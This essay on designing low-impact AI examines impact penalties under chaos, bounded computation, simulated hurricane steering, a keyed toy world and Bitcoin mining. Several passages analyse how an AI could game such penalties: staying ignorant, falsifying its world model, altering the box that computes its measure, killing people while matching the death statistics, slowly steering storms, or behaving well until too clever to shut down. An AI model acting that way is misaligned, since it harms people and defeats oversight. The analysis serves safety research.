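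Of Greaves's cases, a bounded criterion handles only the harmless ones well. If no efficient test favours either world, the AI has no more reason to act than to refrain, and a penalty for the mere difference would apply equally to everything it could do. In the serious cases, there may well be a test with a substantial advantage, but nobody knows how to find it or how to weigh the clues. Unlimited computation would help with only some of these cases, because information is missing too. *Longtermism and computational complexity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines long-run prediction in terms of how computationally hard it is to reason with probabilities.

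An AI could also keep the total constant on purpose. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep yearly deaths unchanged, because it is penalized for changing the statistics. A test that counts only total deaths would miss this, but bounded distance allows every test that runs within t steps, and counting deaths by cause is just as easy. To avoid detection, the AI would have to match the causes, ages and places of death, and every other pattern that an efficient test could check.

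If it managed that, bounded distance would register no impact, even though the AI would have killed people who would otherwise have lived. Most people would condemn such an exchange even if everyone's risk stayed the same. A criterion that compares only the resulting distributions can't rule it out, so forbidding it takes a rule about the act, such as a ban on releasing poison.

### When the agent's own predictions are the standard

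The footnote in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* makes the AI's own estimates the measure of its impact. The designers then don't have to specify another reasoner, but the AI has a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a polluted canal runs past one of two towns and kills 1,000 people there each year. An AI has to reroute it past the other town but doesn't know which town it runs past now. It expects 500 deaths a year in each town whether it acts or not, so by its own estimates its impact on both is zero. If it checked a map, it would learn that rerouting the canal would save 1,000 people a year in one town and kill 1,000 a year in the other, and its impact penalty would jump.

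The inequality between Armstrong's two orders of calculation, |E′(D)| and E′(|D|), explains the incentive to stay ignorant. On average, learning more can only raise |E′(D)|, because it reveals differences that had cancelled, but it leaves E′(|D|) the same. On this account, an AI that estimates what an ideal reasoner would find therefore gains nothing by avoiding the map, because it already knows that one town will gain 1,000 lives and the other will lose as many. But the calculation that removes the incentive also penalizes the AI for the election and every other chaotic effect.

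A bounded reasoner with stated evidence is a middle option between them. If the evidence includes the map, the deaths in the second town are foreseeable whether or not the AI looked at it, just as a driver is at fault for hitting someone a careful driver would have seen. The election is still excused if nobody could have predicted the voter's choice within t steps.

The AI could also corrupt its knowledge instead of limiting it. Naiff and Goel note that an AI that measures impact with its own world model has an incentive to change the model until its plans look harmless. They compare this to an agent tampering with its reward signal, but think the incentive is stronger here because a falsified model also helps the AI achieve its goals in the real world. If the penalty stops the AI from using a river as a drain, the AI can avoid the penalty by making itself believe that the river is empty.

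Armstrong and Levinstein see a related danger in an AI that modifies P′. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They want P′ to be defined abstractly, because if its definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can alter the box. Even with a sound definition, changes in how the AI prepares the inputs to P′ might change what R means. A reasoner specified from outside would be harder to corrupt, but the AI would still have to estimate what that reasoner could predict, and could corrupt the estimate.

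Honest learning also changes which actions count as low impact. Arbital describes an AI whose early model of the world contains only a few causal links. In that model, most actions leave most things alone, so the penalty steers the AI towards modest plans. Later it learns that every action affects everything in its future. If the measure counts affected things, every action now gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the AI's choice. The AI would behave well throughout its training and lose its restraint once it understood physics, perhaps when it had become too clever for anyone to shut down.

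Lindner and colleagues describe another way the penalty can fail as prediction improves. An AI with a powerful physics engine predicts detailed consequences of everything it does, so a strong penalty stops it from acting at all, and a penalty weak enough to let it act may also allow real harm. Weakening its predictions would be a poor remedy, since an AI needs to predict side effects to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all disturbances that do not come from the AI, instead of comparing individual predicted histories. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned this into a working method. Averaging removes differences that other disturbances would swamp, but a reasoner who can measure those disturbances has less left to average over.

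Naiff and Goel want an AI's concept of low impact to stay close to the human one as its world model improves, and report finding little research on the question. One suggestion is to let the AI learn how the world works first, then train a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact without changing the world model. Later updates to the world model would then not disturb the concept. But people can rate only the effects they recognise, so the classifier may miss effects that the AI foresees but the raters do not.

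A fixed outside standard has a similar gap. Suppose the designers excuse any effect an engineer could not predict in a week, and the AI can predict in a minute which wells a chemical will reach. The AI could then poison a chosen well and be excused. To close the gap, the standard has to allow at least as much evidence and computation as the AI has, so it has to rise as the AI improves. The pseudorandom file would still be excused under a much higher limit, provided that the generator is secure and the seed is gone. But better measurements and faster models may make a chemical's path through groundwater predictable, so contamination that was once excused may no longer be.

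## Hurricanes and the limits of weather prediction

Distant storms are the standard example of an effect nobody could have foreseen. They are also a case where a simple impact penalty fails, a problem Yudkowsky, on Arbital, calls permissiveness inside chaotic systems. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its state soon grow into large ones. The atmosphere is chaotic, so whatever an AI does, even switching a few transistors, will eventually rearrange all the air on Earth. If the molecules will end up somewhere else anyway, the AI might as well send them where it wants, for example into a hurricane over a particular city.

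Suppose the penalty R(a) is the average distance between where the molecules end up after action a and where they would have been under the baseline. Given enough time, two atmospheres that started almost identical differ as much as two picked at random from the same season. R(a) is then nearly the same for every action, so it has no more influence on the AI's choice than a count of everything the AI affects. Arbital adds that an AI with several tasks could reduce its later penalties by building a weather-control system during the first task, which would keep the weather on the same course whatever the AI did next.

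Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed two test cases for this problem, in which an AI has to cool a data centre. In the first, the AI can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause an ice age. The ice age would cool the building more efficiently and displace the molecules of the atmosphere no more than normal cooling does. In the second, the number of hurricanes stays about the same whatever the AI does. If it cools the building normally, the hurricanes it causes hit uninhabited land of little value. But it could also hit industrial countries with hurricanes until they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases that make the building hard to cool. In both cases, Filan wants the AI to cool the building normally. Doing nothing also counts as a failure, because an AI that refuses to disturb the air can never act.

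Measuring the average temperature and wind in each region, instead of individual molecules, solves the ice-age case, but counting hurricanes worldwide does not solve the case of the hurricane attack. Bounded distance handles both. The ice age shows up in thermometer readings and the attack in a list of landfalls, while normal cooling leaves the probabilities of both kinds of record practically unchanged.

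In a 2019 online discussion of impact measures, Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem. People leave butterfly effects out when assigning responsibility because they are hard to predict. But an AI might be able to cause them on purpose, and if its penalty ignored them, it could use them to exert influence. The easiest remedy she saw was to restrict the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

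*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives a reason to think such influence has limits. It considers stories in which an AI confined to a box says something that changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI killing everyone. According to the page, no intelligence could plan this, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. An agent can use a butterfly effect only if it can forecast it, or if it can try many actions and keep the one that works. Krakovna's worry and the excuse for distant storms therefore both depend on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

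### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ, and small errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ (here an error, not a distance between distributions). Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the *forecast horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If better instruments make δ ten times smaller, T grows by (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. The gain is the same however good the instruments already were. If errors double every two days, for example, λ is about 0.35 per day and each tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days. Ten such improvements would make δ ten billion times smaller and add about two months to T.

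AI Impacts works through a simplified game of pinball in which the growth rate follows from geometry. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without losing speed. Suppose the ball's path is off sideways by a tiny distance db. A ball whose path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b strikes it at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the angle is off by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce changes the ball's direction by an amount that depends on 2θ, so its new direction is off by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off sideways by at least

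2L dθ = (2L/R) db / cos θ ≥ 5 db

because cos θ is never more than 1.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. In 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Knowing the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre is enough to predict about three bounces, and each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 1.4 more. Better instruments stop helping at the atomic scale, because the more precisely anyone measures the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes.

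The atmosphere may have a stricter limit. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a 2025 paper on the philosophy of the butterfly effect, notes that under the full equations of fluid motion, forecasts have a finite horizon however precise the initial data. This can happen if small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error the size of a weather system takes four days to ruin a forecast, an error half that size takes two days to double, an error a quarter that size takes one day to double, and so on. Then, however fine the measurements, a forecast lasts at most 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days. These numbers are only illustrative, and Park adds that how much small errors affect large-scale weather varies a great deal. AI Impacts puts the practical limit for weather forecasts at about ten days.

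The horizon restricts control much less than prediction. Suppose a magnet under the pinball board corrected the ball's course after every bounce, guided by a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would typically grow to a millimetre or less between corrections, so the ball could keep bouncing between the disks all day. Good players control the ball by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at ramps, where its motion is not chaotic. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable too, if someone readjusts the inputs daily as new uncertainties grow.

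### Missing measurements

The pinball's path is hard to predict because forecasters don't know precisely enough where the ball started, and more computing power would not help with that. A computer can calculate a hundred bounces in an instant, but each bounce uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the starting position. Predicting 12 bounces therefore takes about 28 bits, and predicting 100 takes about 232, far more than any instrument can supply. An ideal reasoner with the same measurements could predict no more bounces than an engineer with a laptop.

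A pseudorandom generator is hard to predict almost entirely because the predictor lacks computation, since the only missing information is a short seed. The theorems about generators therefore don't establish the limits of weather forecasting, and those limits don't depend on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. Chaos also doesn't make a process pseudorandom. A generator's output has to pass every efficient test for randomness, but a quick test can find many patterns in the weather, such as the seasons or the fact that a hurricane is never far from where it was an hour ago.

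Chaos is compatible with the rule that an ideal reasoner's uncertainty, measured in bits, cannot grow in a deterministic world. The unmeasured details of the atmosphere amount to an enormous number of bits from the beginning. At first, they concern things that hardly anyone cares about, such as the eddies behind a barn. Over time, the positions of hurricanes come to depend on these details, though the total uncertainty stays the same.

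Computation matters within the horizon because a forecaster with a poor model can make bad predictions from good measurements. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models for Generation of High-resolution Tropical Cyclones*, report that AI models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better than conventional numerical models. The AI models still have difficulty forecasting very strong storms, and their training tends to blur small-scale features.

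Forecasting models start from largely the same observations, so most of the improvement probably comes from better modelling. A rule that excused whatever forecasters in 2020 could not predict would therefore already be out of date for storms a few days away, but it would still be sound for storms a year away, because no model can make up for missing measurements.

### How a tornado can depend on a butterfly

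A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later a tornado strikes Texas. Park defends two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that the tornado very probably would not have happened if the butterfly had not flapped and everything else had been the same. The second is that the flap did not make the tornado any more likely.

The explanation turns on the difference between an event and the exact way in which it happens. "The butterfly flaps" covers countless slightly different movements, and "the butterfly does not flap" covers countless slightly different ways of sitting still. Hold the rest of the atmosphere fixed in its exact state k. Each exact movement then either leads to the tornado or does not. Over a month, chaos mixes the possible futures as thoroughly as water mixes a drop of ink, so the movements that lead to the tornado make up the same tiny share of the flaps as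 of the non-flaps:

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

Suppose that share is one in a million. Without the flap, the tornado would then have had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, so it almost certainly wouldn't have happened. The same is true of nearly any other change in the distant past. Such a change can alter whether the tornado occurs without making it more or less likely.

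A sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but for the more ordinary reason that the tornado would have come no matter how anyone sneezed. Park points out that a statistician who knew only that two events were independent could not tell these situations apart.

Park writes about causation rather than safety, but the result helps compare Armstrong's two ways of calculating impact. Let p be the tornado's probability. One way subtracts the AI's own estimate of that probability without the flap from its estimate with the flap, which gives about 0. The other takes the size of the difference that an ideal reasoner would find, given the exact state of the air, and averages it over the possible states. This gives about 2p(1 − p), the chance that the tornado strikes in exactly one of the two worlds. For an event with probability ½, such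 as rain on a given day in a wet climate, the average difference is also ½. Adding up such differences over every place and every day would give a huge penalty for a flap that favours no outcome.

Theories of causation differ on whether the flap caused the tornado, and Park concludes that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no definite answer. A safety criterion doesn't need one. It can allow the flap because the flap doesn't change the probabilities, and still rule out an act that does.

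The independence holds only if the probability is spread fairly smoothly over the exact ways of flapping, so it fails for anyone who can pick the one flap in a million that leads to a tornado. Park thinks this would take godlike powers of both control and prediction, which is plausible for a single flap a month in advance. But in simulations, researchers have begun to pick larger changes that lead to a chosen outcome a few days later.

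### Steering storms in simulation

*Steering* means choosing actions so that an outcome falls in a target set more often than it would by chance. AI weather models are well suited to finding such actions because they run quickly and their software can calculate how a slight change to each part of the initial weather would affect the forecast. A search can then adjust all the parts together, in small steps that bring the predicted storm closer to the target.

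Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, applied this method to Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022. They wanted it to behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. (A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but has not happened yet.) They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines conventional physics with learned corrections, and minimised

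J = (x − g)² + (penalty for changing the initial weather) + (penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour)

Here x measures the air pressure forecast for 48 hours later near where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target.

After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm followed its original track for about a day and a half, then turned sharply west to the target. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for the real Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The initial changes were modest, with Fiona starting at 979 hPa instead of 987. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially a slight westward shift of a trough, a dip in the high-altitude winds. Those outside changes alone produced a storm of 954 hPa, whereas changes confined to the hurricane mainly delayed its journey north. When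 Hakim and Agrawal made the penalty for altering the initial weather ten times larger, the storm still reached 950 hPa. The same method sent four other Atlantic hurricanes to the coast, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

The researchers also tried 1,000 random changes to Fiona's initial temperatures, with the same average size as the chosen changes in a comparison region. None produced a storm remotely similar in position or strength to the one the chosen changes produced. If each random change had a 0.3% chance of doing so, at least one success in 1,000 attempts would have been about 95% likely. The chosen changes therefore steered the storm because of how they were selected, not because of their size. In this model, a careless disturbance and a deliberate one can be equally large but have very different foreseeable effects.

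Hakim and Agrawal stress that their results do not give the probability of such storms. The altered trough was about as cold as any on record for the time of year. The model's grid squares are about 300 km wide, too coarse to show the core of a hurricane, though finer versions of the model produced similar storms of 927 and 929 hPa. The search also changed the model's numbers over a wide area, which is far easier than changing the real atmosphere.

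Huang (2026), in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, simulated an intervention that is at least related to something people do. Cloud seeding releases particles that make water vapour freeze, which warms the air. Huang added a powerful version of this to a seven-day forecast of Sandy in Aurora, an AI weather model, at three Caribbean sites between about 600 and 1,400 km from the storm. To choose the sites, Huang mapped where the winds would pull neighbouring parcels of air apart fastest. Within 300 km of each site, the seeding warmed moist air by an average of 13 to 21 °C, depending on the height. Weaker seeding and other locations gave very different results:

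| Change to the initial weather | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Seeding at the three chosen sites | 361 km |
| The same seeding at random sites (average of five trials) | 98 km |
| Chosen sites, half the seeding efficiency | 121 km |
| Chosen sites, one-sixth of the efficiency (close to realistic) | 9 km |
| Chosen sites, radius of 100 km instead of 300 km | 18 km |
| Warming of up to 2.5 °C over wide areas at three Pacific sites | 508 km |

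After five days, the seeding had moved Sandy by only about 36 km. Sandy was then approaching a trough that could send it either west to New Jersey or out to sea, and over the next two days the shift grew tenfold, to 361 km. That is a growth rate λ of about 1.15 per day, or a doubling every 14 hours. An agent that knows where such a branching point lies can therefore achieve much more than one that intervenes at random.

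The Pacific sites were almost 9,000 km away, and their influence took about 90 hours to reach Sandy as a wave in the jet stream. The mapping method that had worked in the Caribbean failed in the Pacific. Huang found the effective longitude by testing 25 locations in the model, and explained afterwards why that longitude worked.

The "small" interventions in these experiments are much larger than real cloud seeding. Each seeded circle covers about 280,000 square kilometres, while real campaigns cover 1,000 to 10,000 and increase precipitation by 5 to 15%. Warming the air in each circle takes roughly 10¹⁹ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in a week, though in the simulation the freezing vapour supplies this heat. Huang describes the work as a theoretical study of sensitivity. Aurora does not enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and Huang treats Sandy as part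 of the model's training period.

In the essay *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose using such nudges to defend against disasters. In their Aurora experiments, warming the air by about 7 to 10 °C at two or three sites moved Sandy by some 322 km, made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10 °C milder at its coldest, and cut the water vapour carried by a band of moist air by about 5%. They report control inputs that use less than 2% of the system's energy, but that figure comes from toy models with a handful of equations, not from these experiments. They want to repeat the nudges and correct them with fresh measurements, much as the magnet corrects the pinball. They also recognise that moving a storm can help people in one country and harm people in another, which raises questions of consent and liability.

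A search for changes that move a simulated storm may only find the simulator's mistakes. Froelich and Engelke could control the tracks of cyclones in another AI model, GraphCast, but the resulting storms had unrealistic patterns of wind and temperature. Zhu and An (2026), in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, report that AI weather models often have trouble with sensitivity to initial changes. However, *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2026) describes a similar search over five-day forecasts of twelve cyclones, in which the chosen changes grew substantially in a conventional weather model as well as in an AI one. Well-chosen changes therefore probably do matter more than random ones, though the particular distances and pressures are much less certain.

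### What agents can foresee and steer

Forecasters can predict a hurricane's path several days ahead with useful accuracy, and they could also predict the effect of a large enough disturbance. An agent able to warm the air as strongly as in Huang's main experiment could therefore not claim that Sandy's new course was an accident. With roughly realistic seeding, the storm shifts by 9 km after a week, which is too small to matter when errors of 100 or 200 km often decide whether a forecast gets the landfall right. Nobody has yet shown that they can steer a real hurricane, and forecasters cannot predict which of next year's hurricanes will change course because of a data centre's cooling system.

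Long-run averages are easier to predict than individual storms. Park's butterfly changes only the state from which the weather develops, and the atmosphere then returns to its usual statistics. An ice age also changes those statistics, because it alters conditions such as ice cover and sea temperature. An AI that warmed the tropical Atlantic and so made hurricanes more frequent would have a foreseeable effect for decades, even though nobody could predict the weather on any particular day. Chaos therefore does not make the effect in Filan's ice-age case unforeseeable.

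The excuse also depends on how far ahead the AI has to look. If an AI had done Huang's seeding and checked its effects over five days, it would have counted a shift of 36 km, a tenth of the shift it would have counted over seven days. The AI's designers would have to set the period according to what forecasters can predict, and lengthen it as forecasts improve.

A criterion also has to handle repeated corrections. An agent that could nudge storms every day might keep them away from one country, or send them to another, for years without ever forecasting more than a week ahead. An observer who knew the agent's aim could predict this result even though they could not predict the individual nudges, just as we can predict that a driver will get home without predicting every turn of the wheel. To count the result as foreseeable, the criterion has to compare the baseline with everything the agent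 will do, rather than with one action at a time.

### Penalties in a partly observed world

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that any method for limiting side effects must work in chaotic environments that the AI can only partly observe. Almost every system people care about is like this, with board games the main exception, and physics limits how far better instruments can help. Even an AI that fully understood human values could therefore cause a catastrophe, because it would not know what its actions would lead to. They also want methods to guarantee safety before the AI first acts in the real world and to permit some large effects, since an AI might need to protect people from another AI.

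Schimpf and Fluri examine three leading methods and find that none of them works under chaos and partial observation. *Relative reachability* penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, and *future tasks* rewards it for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. The methods assume that the AI sees the complete state of its environment, and they require it to simulate what happens next, so its errors accumulate. They are most hopeful about attainable utility preservation, which might not need a complete view if the AI can still learn to estimate how well it could pursue the other goals. Schimpf and Fluri argue for these conclusions but have not run experiments.

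They think accumulated error hurts the future-tasks method most, because it compares the present with a world in which the AI has been idle from the start, and the AI has to simulate that world for as long as it runs. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, in the versions they discuss, start a new comparison at each step, so errors have less time to grow.

Schimpf and Fluri do not apply starting afresh to hurricanes, but doing so would hide slow steering, because the AI compares each day's nudge with a world that its earlier nudges have already shaped. Keeping the original baseline would expose the steering, but once the forecast horizon has passed, the AI can no longer work out which storms would have occurred without it. It can still use the usual frequency of hurricanes in each region as its baseline. A few seasons of landfalls would then reveal an AI that was directing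 hurricanes at industrial countries, even if nobody could say where any one storm would otherwise have gone.

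## A toy world with a secret key, and Bitcoin mining

Storms are hard to predict mainly because measurements are missing, so the weather is a poor place to find out how far limited computation alone restrains an agent. A small artificial world is better. Imagine a control panel with 128 switches, a button and 128 lamps. An action a is a setting of the switches followed by a press of the button, and the outcome is the pattern of lamps that comes on:

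y = Fₖ(a)

F is a keyed pseudorandom function, which looks random to any bounded reasoner without its key. The key k consists of 128 coin tosses that the panel's maker recorded and sealed inside. The same setting always gives the same pattern. The agent knows F but not k. If the first 20 lamps all come on, a floodgate opens upstream. The target T is the set of patterns in which they do. Its probability p is its share of all possible patterns, which is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

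### An untried setting

Suppose the agent has tried a few settings, has watched the lamps, and now picks a setting that it has not tried. Let h be the probability that this setting opens the gate. Then

| h − p | ≤ ε

where ε is the largest advantage against F of any test that runs for about as long as the agent does. The proof is a *reduction*: it turns any agent that beats chance into a test that breaks F.

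1. Give a test D a sealed box that returns a 128-bit value for any setting. The box contains either Fₖ with a random key or a function whose values are all independent and random, and D has to tell which.

2. D runs the agent. Whenever the agent tries a setting, D puts that setting into the box and shows the agent the result as a pattern of lamps.

3. When the agent names its untried setting, D puts that into the box as well. D answers "yes" if the first 20 bits of the result are all 1.

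4. If the box contains Fₖ, the agent is facing the real panel, so D answers "yes" with probability h. If the box contains a random function, the value at a new setting is independent of everything the agent has seen. No choice is then better than any other, and D answers "yes" with probability exactly p.

5. The advantage of D is therefore |h − p|, which cannot exceed ε.

If F is secure, ε is negligible. The bound holds in both directions, so the agent can neither open the gate nor keep it shut noticeably more reliably than chance. Cryptographers use the same argument to show that a keyed pseudorandom function can authenticate messages, since nobody without the key can guess the value for a new message. The proof works unchanged when the "message" is an action.

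It does need a target that D can recognise quickly without the key. Suppose T were instead the set of all patterns the panel produces when the first 64 switches are off. At most 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ patterns belong to this set, so its probability is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, but the agent can hit it every time by leaving those switches off. This doesn't undermine F, because saying that the agent hit T only describes which switches it used.

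Before the first trial, an ideal reasoner lacks the key, as the bounded agent does, and can do hardly better than chance. After only two trials, it can almost surely identify k, much as it could identify a generator's seed from enough output, and can then open the gate whenever it likes.

So far, a criterion based on bounded distance gives a sensible answer. Let the baseline be a₀, the setting the panel would have had without the agent, and suppose nobody has seen what a₀ does. To anyone without the key, the patterns for a₀ and for the agent's untried setting both look like 128 coin tosses, so if the gate opens, the agent was unlucky.

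### Trying settings and repeating the best

Now let the agent try q different settings and then repeat one that opened the gate, if it found any. Its chance of having found one is

1 − (1 − p)^q ≈ qp, as long as qp is small.

A thousand trials raise the chance from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and 2²⁰ trials raise it to 63%. We can measure this kind of steering in bits, as the logarithm of the factor by which the agent has multiplied its chance:

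log₂(qp / p) = log₂ q

A thousand trials give about 10 bits, and each doubling adds one more. The measure stops rising at log₂(1/p), here 20 bits, when the agent is certain to succeed.

Planning the trials cleverly doesn't help, because a failed trial rules out one setting but doesn't help the agent choose the next one. With a random function in the box, q trials and a final choice test at most q + 1 values, so the agent succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)p. D can run the whole search, including the final choice, and check whether the final pattern is in T, so with the real panel the agent succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)p + ε.

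Repeating a successful setting helps only if the panel responds to it the same way each time. If the function also took the date as an input, yesterday's successful setting would count as untried today, and the agent's chance of opening the gate would fall back to p. The atmosphere is closer to this version of the panel, because nobody can repeat a wing flap in exactly the same air. An agent that needs the gate to open only once, however, doesn't have to repeat a setting. A careless agent that tries a million new settings for some innocent reason will probably flood the valley by accident. Anyone could foresee that one of the settings would probably cause a flood, even though nobody could foresee which one.

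### An agent that knows the key

Trials on the real panel are slow, and other people can see them. An agent that knows k can run the same search by computing Fₖ(a) for one setting after another, and touch the switches only when it has found what it wants. At a billion computations a second, it needs about a millisecond to find a setting that opens the gate, and an onlooker sees only one action, soon followed by a flood. In an hour, the agent could probably find a setting that puts any 41 lamps in the pattern it wants.

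The agent may not need to search. If the panel's maker used AES, a common cipher that uses a key to turn 128 bits into another 128 bits, an agent with the key could pick the pattern it wanted and decrypt it to get the switch settings. That one computation would give it the full 128 bits of steering. Cryptographers value AES because its output looks random to anyone without the key, but this doesn't limit what someone with the key can do.

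The protection weakens quickly as an agent learns more of the key. An agent that knows 88 bits and has seen the result of one trial can search the 2⁴⁰ possibilities for the rest in about 18 minutes, at the same billion computations a second. The proof in the box assumes that the key is random and wholly unknown to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has learned most of the key from a careless engineer.

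### How Bitcoin miners search

Miners search by simulation on an enormous scale in Bitcoin, a payment system with no central bank. Bitcoin's users share a record of all payments, and miners are computers that compete to add the next page, or *block*. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013) note in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* that the system depends on well-known cryptographic standards such as SHA-256. SHA-256 is a public function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, called the input's *hash*. It has no key, so a miner, like an agent that already knows the panel's key, can work out the result of any action before taking it.

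1. The miner collects new transactions and adds one that pays it a reward.

2. It builds a header of 80 bytes. This contains the hash of the previous block, a summary of the transactions, the time, the current target and a freely chosen 32-bit number called the *nonce*.

3. It applies SHA-256 twice and reads the result as a number. If the number is at or below the target, the miner publishes the block and collects the reward.

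4. Otherwise it changes the nonce and computes again. After all 2³² nonces have failed, it changes something else, such as the time or some spare characters in the reward transaction, and starts over.

Bitfinity's *SHA‑256*, a beginner's introduction, describes mining as a guess-and-check lottery and warns against the popular idea that miners solve complex mathematical problems. A failed hash doesn't indicate which nonce to try next.

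Bitcoin's *difficulty* D compares the current target with the easiest one that the system allows, which about one hash in 2³² meets. A miner therefore needs D × 2³² hashes on average. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), D rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. The expected number of hashes for one block is then

145.09 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 6.23 × 10²³ ≈ 2⁷⁹

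and the chance p that any one hash succeeds is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴. A single computer trying a billion hashes a second would need about 20 million years. All the miners together compute about 1.04 × 10²¹ hashes a second, so one of them succeeds roughly every ten minutes. Each block is the product of about 79 bits of steering. On the control panel, this would be enough to set 79 of the 128 lamps. Setting all 128 by search would take the entire Bitcoin network about ten billion years.

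The miners do have a small shortcut. SHA-256 reads its input in pieces of 64 bytes, and the nonce is in the second piece of the header, so a miner can process the first piece once and reuse the result for every nonce. This saves about a third of the work, which counts as 0.6 bits of steering. A method that picked out promising headers a thousand times faster than hashing them would count as 10 bits.

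No publicly known method does this. At the bitcoin price on 27 November, the reward for new blocks came to about $27 million a day, so people have had good reason to look for a shortcut, but a miner who found one would also have good reason to keep it secret. Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that designers of hash functions try to remove any structure that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply than as a long series of elementary operations. His example is BLAKE3, which serves a similar purpose to SHA-256 and mixes additions with bitwise operations so that neither kind has a simple description in terms of the other. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, likewise finds a high ratio of "muddle to mathematics" in SHA-256. These are reasons to be confident that no shortcut exists, but they don't prove it. Cook was writing a week before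 Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards.

### Predicting and steering

To predict is to start from an action and name its outcome. To steer is to start from a set of outcomes and find an action that leads there. Someone who can do one can't necessarily do the other, as the panel shows. The chances in this table are for opening the floodgate:

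| What the agent has | Its forecast for an untried setting | Chance of opening the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No key, no trials | No better than chance | 0.0001% |
| No key, 1,000 trials on the panel | No better than chance | 0.1% |
| The key, and time for one computation | Exact | 0.0002% |
| The key, and time for a billion computations | Exact | Almost 100% |

The agent with 1,000 trials steers a thousand times better than chance but still can't predict what any new setting will do. The agent with the key and a single computation can predict any setting perfectly, but it has time to check only one before it acts. If that setting works, the agent uses it. Otherwise it picks another blindly, so it is only twice as likely to succeed as an agent that guesses. One-way functions separate predicting from steering as far as possible, because computing the output of a given input is fast but finding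 an input for a chosen output is infeasible.

A third party may also find the result of steering much easier to predict than the action. When blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, the chance that no miner finds one within an hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. Anyone can therefore predict, with a 99.75% chance of being right, that somebody will publish a header whose hash meets the target within the hour, but nobody can predict what the header will be. Miners produced 2,016 such headers in the 13 days before the November adjustment, though a header picked blindly would almost never have met the target. Blind choice would also have been very unlikely to send the simulated hurricane west to New Jersey, as a search did.

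Foreseeability is therefore a poor substitute for control. A safety reviewer could examine a miner's choice of nonce in two ways. The first is to average the nonce's effect over all the headers it might belong to, but every nonce succeeds once in 6 × 10²³ cases, so every choice scores zero. The second is to compute the hash and compare it with the hash of the baseline header, but every other header's hash also differs from the baseline's, so every choice gets the maximum score. Neither method distinguishes a nonce that the miner took at random from one that it found after a search of 10²³ steps, unless the reviewer already knows which outcomes the miner was after.

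### The best action within a budget

The trouble is in the order of the steps. A criterion for fixed actions takes one setting a, averages over everything the agent might not know, including the key, and finds no difference from the baseline. It does this for each setting in turn and finds nothing every time. But an agent that searches doesn't commit itself to a setting beforehand. It looks at the evidence first and then chooses, so its action depends on the key, and the averaging has to come last:

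maxₐ Pr[Fₖ(a) ∈ T] ≤ max over A of Pr[Fₖ(A(e)) ∈ T]

Here e is the agent's evidence and A is a procedure that turns evidence into an action. The best the agent can do is about p on the left and about qp on the right. Armstrong's two ways of calculating impact differ for a similar reason.

A criterion that covers search has to compare the baseline with the best action that the agent can find within its budget. Extending the bounded distance in this way gives

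I(t, q) = max over A of Δₜ( F(s, A(e)), F(s, a₀) )

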